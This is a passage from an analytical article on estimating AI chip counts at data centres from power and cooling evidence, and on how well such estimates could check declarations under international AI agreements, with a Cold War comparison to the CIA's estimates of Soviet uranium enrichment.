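Data from supercomputers at government laboratories provide a separate test of the last step, from power to number of chips, because the operators often publish both the number of accelerators and the measured power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cannot provide this test, because comparing its power figures with its chip counts would only reproduce the assumed overhead.

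The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has nearly 38,000 AMD accelerators, each rated at up to 560 watts. It draws about 25 MW during the benchmark used to rank supercomputers. Multiplying each chip's rating by the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74 gives 0.97 kW per chip. Dividing 25 MW by that figure would give an estimate of about 26,000 chips, almost a third too few.

This is partly because Frontier has only one ordinary processor for every four accelerators, while a GB200 rack has one for every two. The benchmark figure is also measured power, while the formula uses the sum of the ratings. Frontier therefore shows the risk of applying one company's overhead to another company's servers. It isn't strong evidence about AI data centers, which use different networks and storage, but the error is in the same direction as in the table above.

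### Comparing the sites with global chip sales

The sites in Epoch AI's database can't contain more chips than manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), based on dividing their combined capacity by a world total from its chip sales database. According to 404 Media, the share was 15% in November 2025. It has grown mainly because the database has expanded from 13 sites to 99, so the increase doesn't show that the individual estimates have become more accurate.

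This check would catch only very large errors. The true share would be 23% if every site estimate were twice as high as it should be, and 92% if every estimate were half what it should be. Both are possible, though 92% would be surprising for a database that leaves out many smaller sites. Only an underestimate by a factor of more than about 2.2 across the whole database would imply more chips than the world total.

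The comparison for a single company can be even weaker. In Epoch AI's table of computing capacity by site and date, the Google sites running at the end of 2025 add up to about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI separately estimates that Google owned 4.9 million H100e of chips at that time, including Nvidia's, so the listed sites account for about 19% of the total. A low share is expected because Google has many other data centers, but the site estimates could all be several times too high or too low without contradicting the total.

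The sales figures are also uncertain. The Decoder notes that they rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Amazon's are partly circular, as described earlier, so an error in the power figure for its buildings could raise or lower both sides of the comparison.

Sales data would provide a stronger test for a company that puts nearly all its chips in a few known buildings and publishes how many it bought. The estimates for those buildings should add up to almost all the chips it bought, so an error of 20% or 30% would be visible.

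## Checking a declared chip count under an international agreement

So far, chip counts have come from companies that chose to publish them or had to inform investors. Several proposed international agreements on AI would instead require states to declare their chips, and other states would want to check the declarations. An estimate from outside could expose only a large discrepancy. Given the error range calculated earlier, the estimate would have to be about twice the declared number to be good evidence against the declaration.

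### What the proposals use outside evidence for

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. Both methods are mainly for finding undeclared sites. For declared sites, the proposals rely more on people and equipment inside the building, and seven of the eight include on-site inspectors.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images and energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without another state's permission. It suggests estimating a data center's computing from the energy it receives, but warns that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. Inspectors would make a finer check by comparing the identifier on each chip with the declared inventory.

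Baker, Kulp and colleagues give outside evidence a smaller role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features in the chips, power meters next to them, and whistleblower programs. They consider satellite images and public information less robust and include them only as supplements. Lennart Heim, a coauthor, had already doubted that satellite images could show how many chips a building contains.

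*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check called power accounting. Inspectors use the chip formula in reverse to calculate how much power the declared chips should draw, then compare the result with the site's actual draw. For example, 36,000 GB200 chips need about 75 MW of IT power at full rating. If the IT equipment drew 110 MW, the extra 35 MW could power about 17,000 more chips. The check is harder in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

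FAS recommends satellite images as one element of verification and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own imagery team. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA uses images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. An AI agency could likewise use chip estimates to decide which sites to visit first.

### How large the discrepancy has to be

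Suppose a state declares 36,000 GB200 chips at a site, in 500 racks of 72. Other states estimate the number from outside, and 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 1.7 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, one estimate in ten will be more than 1.7 times too high even when the declaration is honest. To reduce false alarms to one in 20, the alarm threshold has to be at the upper end of the 90% range, which is 1.98 times the declared number, or about 71,000 chips. Many false declarations would pass this test. The table shows the chance of an alarm for different true numbers of chips, with this threshold and with a lower one.

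| True number / declared number | Alarm at 1.98 times | Alarm at 1.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 5% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 92% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% |

A state that has twice as many chips as it declared has about an even chance of passing the stricter test. An estimate that agrees with the declaration is therefore weak evidence that the declaration is true.

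The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the only consequence is an inspection, the lower threshold may be better, even though it would cause about ten false alarms for every 100 honest sites. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. An AI agreement with a similar number could cover ten unnecessary visits.

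An accusation or a sanction needs much stronger evidence. If two sites out of 100 had twice their declared number of chips, the threshold of 1.98 would produce about five false alarms and one correct alarm. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 100 honest sites below 5% would require a threshold of about 3.9, assuming the errors at different sites are independent.

Partly filled buildings would also cause false alarms. A state might truthfully declare 36,000 chips in a building designed for 72,000 because the rest have not arrived. The illustrative range of 1.7 allows for some uncertainty about occupancy, but not for a half-empty building. States could avoid this problem by declaring each building's power capacity and installation schedule along with its chip count.

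An estimate that is too low makes undeclared chips harder to detect. If a state ran its data centers as Meta does, and the usual formula again underestimated the chip count by 22%, a site would need about 2.5 times the declared number of chips before the typical estimate reached the alarm threshold.

The limits in the proposals are much finer than this. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. Another proposal would require a license above 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is about 500 H100s at their 8-bit rate. About 200 GB200 chips would reach that threshold, and adding them to a site with 36,000 would raise its power needs by about half a percent, which is too small a change to detect with any estimate based on chillers or substations.

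### What inspectors' readings would add

Inspectors could replace the most uncertain inputs with measurements. The next table starts from the same illustrative errors that gave the 1.7 range and leaves out those that each measurement would eliminate. A meter measures how much power the equipment draws, but not how close the chips are to full power, so the rows with a meter add an error of a factor of 1.2. The 1.05 in the last row allows for racks that are not completely full.

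| What inspectors know | 80% range | Alarm threshold | Chips, if 36,000 declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 | 1.98 | 71,000 |
| Chip model | 1.50 | 1.69 | 61,000 |
| Metered IT power | 1.50 | 1.69 | 61,000 |
| Meter and chip model | 1.26 | 1.34 | 48,000 |
| Rack count and chip model | 1.05 | 1.07 | 38,000 |

Metering the power and knowing the chip model help about equally, and together they reduce the smallest excess that inspectors could detect from 35,000 chips to 12,000. Counting racks is better still because it makes the power calculation unnecessary, but inspectors would have to open some of the racks. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack has 72 chips and Meta's has 36, so a count of closed racks could be wrong by a factor of two.

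The error of 1.2 for the meter may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues list predicting a cluster's power draw from its workload as an open research problem. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by asking the operator to run all the declared chips at full power for an hour while they watched the meter. If the building drew much more power than the declared chips could use, it would contain other equipment that needed an explanation. A low reading would be weaker evidence, because chips that are switched off use no power.

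Confirming that a site is off is much easier than counting its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that other states could verify a shutdown from the site's power draw, knowledge of its on-site generation, and possibly thermal images. A site that is completely shut down should draw almost no power, so uncertainty about the chip model hardly matters. However, a complete shutdown would also stop any ordinary computing in the same building.

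### Calibration at a known site

A joint visit to one site can improve the estimates for others. Suppose the cooling model gives 100 MW of IT power for a building, and inspectors find that its equipment needs 125 MW. The estimate was 20% too low, perhaps because the operator's cooling water is warmer than the model assumes. Estimates for the operator's other buildings with the same chillers and water temperature probably have a similar error, and analysts can correct for it.

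The benefit depends on how similar the sites are. If the correlation between the errors at two sites is ρ, and f is the error factor before the visit, the factor f′ that remains at the second site is:

ln f′ = ln f × √(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the cooling model's error from a factor of 1.4 to 1.22, but a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to 1.34. At a correlation of 0.5, the analysts should apply only half of the correction from the first site, on the log scale. Applying all of it would leave the error at the second site as large as before, because much of the error they measured at the first site was specific to that site.

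During the visit, the inspecting side would also measure how much power the servers and switches use per chip. If that figure is known, the correlation is 0.8, and the chip model at the second site is confirmed, the alarm threshold there would fall from 1.69 to about 1.4. An honest state would also benefit, because it would face fewer false alarms. The inspecting side should choose the site to visit, or draw it at random, because a site chosen by the host may not be typical.

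An inspection also provides a baseline for later images. Suppose inspectors count 36,000 chips in a building with 60 chillers, and a year later an image shows 90 chillers of the same model. Total cooling capacity has risen by half, whatever the capacity of each chiller. The new chillers may be spares or serve chips that have not arrived, but the state should be able to say which. Satellite images suit this use well because FAS finds them better at tracking construction than at monitoring a finished site. They would not show whether chips inside the building had been replaced, so inspectors would have to return from time to time.

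Baker and colleagues suggest starting even earlier, by borrowing the IAEA's practice of verifying a facility's design, which includes visits during construction to check that the building matches its declared plans. Analysts would then know the capacity of the electrical and cooling equipment before any chips arrived.

### When a state does not cooperate

Most of the successful estimates described earlier used information from utilities' announcements, permits or company filings. A state that wants to keep its data centers secret need not publish any of these. Analysts would then lose both the figures and the chance to find mistakes by comparing their estimates with the documents.

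Power monitoring has a similar weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that it requires the cooperation of utilities. Even a cooperative utility has no readings for a site with a private power supply. If the building also houses ordinary servers or other heavy equipment, the total power is weak evidence of the number of AI chips. And if the state designs its own chips and publishes no specifications, outsiders don't know how much power each chip needs or how much computing it does.

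Suppose that under these conditions the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.6 because of IT power, 1.7 because of chip type, and 1.5 because of the share of equipment used for AI. These figures are guesses, although Epoch AI's revised estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu changed the number of chips by a factor of 1.7. If the error for overheads is still a factor of 1.15, the combined 80% range is a factor of 2.3, and the alarm threshold rises to 2.9 times the declared count. A declaration of 36,000 chips would then raise an alarm only if the estimate exceeded 104,000.

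Even that threshold is valid only if the errors are accidental. Epoch AI derived its range for the cooling model from sites whose owners had little reason to mislead anyone about their chillers. A government making a false declaration would know it was being checked, so its site would not be a random draw from the same distribution. The probabilities in the tables above therefore give the rate of false alarms for honest states, but the chance of detecting a dishonest state could be much lower than those tables indicate.

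### The power supply of Soviet enrichment plants

During the Cold War, U.S. intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in estimating how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing for nuclear weapons. The Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and consumes enormous amounts of electricity. Lowenhaupt, a member of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, wrote in *The Decryption of a Picture* that a plant's output was proportional to its power consumption. But the power supply was also secret, and censors removed information about it from Soviet publications.

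In August 1958, Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves found a photograph of the control room for the Urals electricity network in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. A diagram of the network covered the wall, with tape hiding the names and meters. Reeves, who had controlled the power flow around Boston for a utility, recognized one hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.

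Reports from visitors helped Reeves read the rest of the diagram. A British delegation had toured two power stations in the region in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other. The diagram had five and eight symbols for those stations, so Reeves could infer that each symbol stood for a generator and count the generators at stations no foreigner had seen. A joint visit to a data center could calibrate an estimate of its chip count in a similar way.

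The work took about five months. Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, reports from returning prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. A Soviet book marking 40 years of electric power in the Urals said that a line completed in 1951 ran 102 miles from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to the city of Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived instead at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.

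In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed it that July, and analysts concluded from the images that his figure was about 10% too high. That is impressively close for an estimate from a censored photograph, though Lowenhaupt was comparing it with another outside estimate rather than a meter reading. Reeves also estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, but clouds hid that site from the U-2.

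Estimating uranium output from power was less reliable. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but was very unsure how efficiently they used it. It had also missed the Soviet Union's use of gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed and need far less electricity than diffusion. In a 1964 estimate, it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium with centrifuges, partly because its diffusion plants were so large. But by that year an industrial centrifuge plant was fully operational at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had worked out.

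According to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004), the Soviet Union installed its first industrial centrifuges inside a diffusion building. By the time centrifuges had completely replaced diffusion, Soviet enrichment plants used about a tenth of the electricity and had two to three times the capacity. Each megawatt-hour therefore produced 20 to 30 times as much enrichment. An analyst still using the old ratio of enrichment to electricity would have concluded from the drop in power use that production had fallen by about 90%, even though capacity had grown.

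Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet enrichment work up to 1988. An estimate based only on the diffusion plants' power use would have missed that share, even if the power figure were exact.

A new chip generation changes the ratio in the same way, though by less. Replacing H100s with Rubins on the same power supply would multiply a site's computing by 3.6 while reducing the number of chips. A declared chip count is therefore of little use unless the declaration also names the chip model and inspectors can confirm that model.

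Other states have one advantage over the CIA. Soviet factories made centrifuges out of the agency's sight, but the supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. These companies' records could show which chips a state might have and roughly how many. A state with its own chip factories is closer to the Soviet case, and inspectors would need to test a sample of its chips before they could estimate its computing power from its electricity supply.
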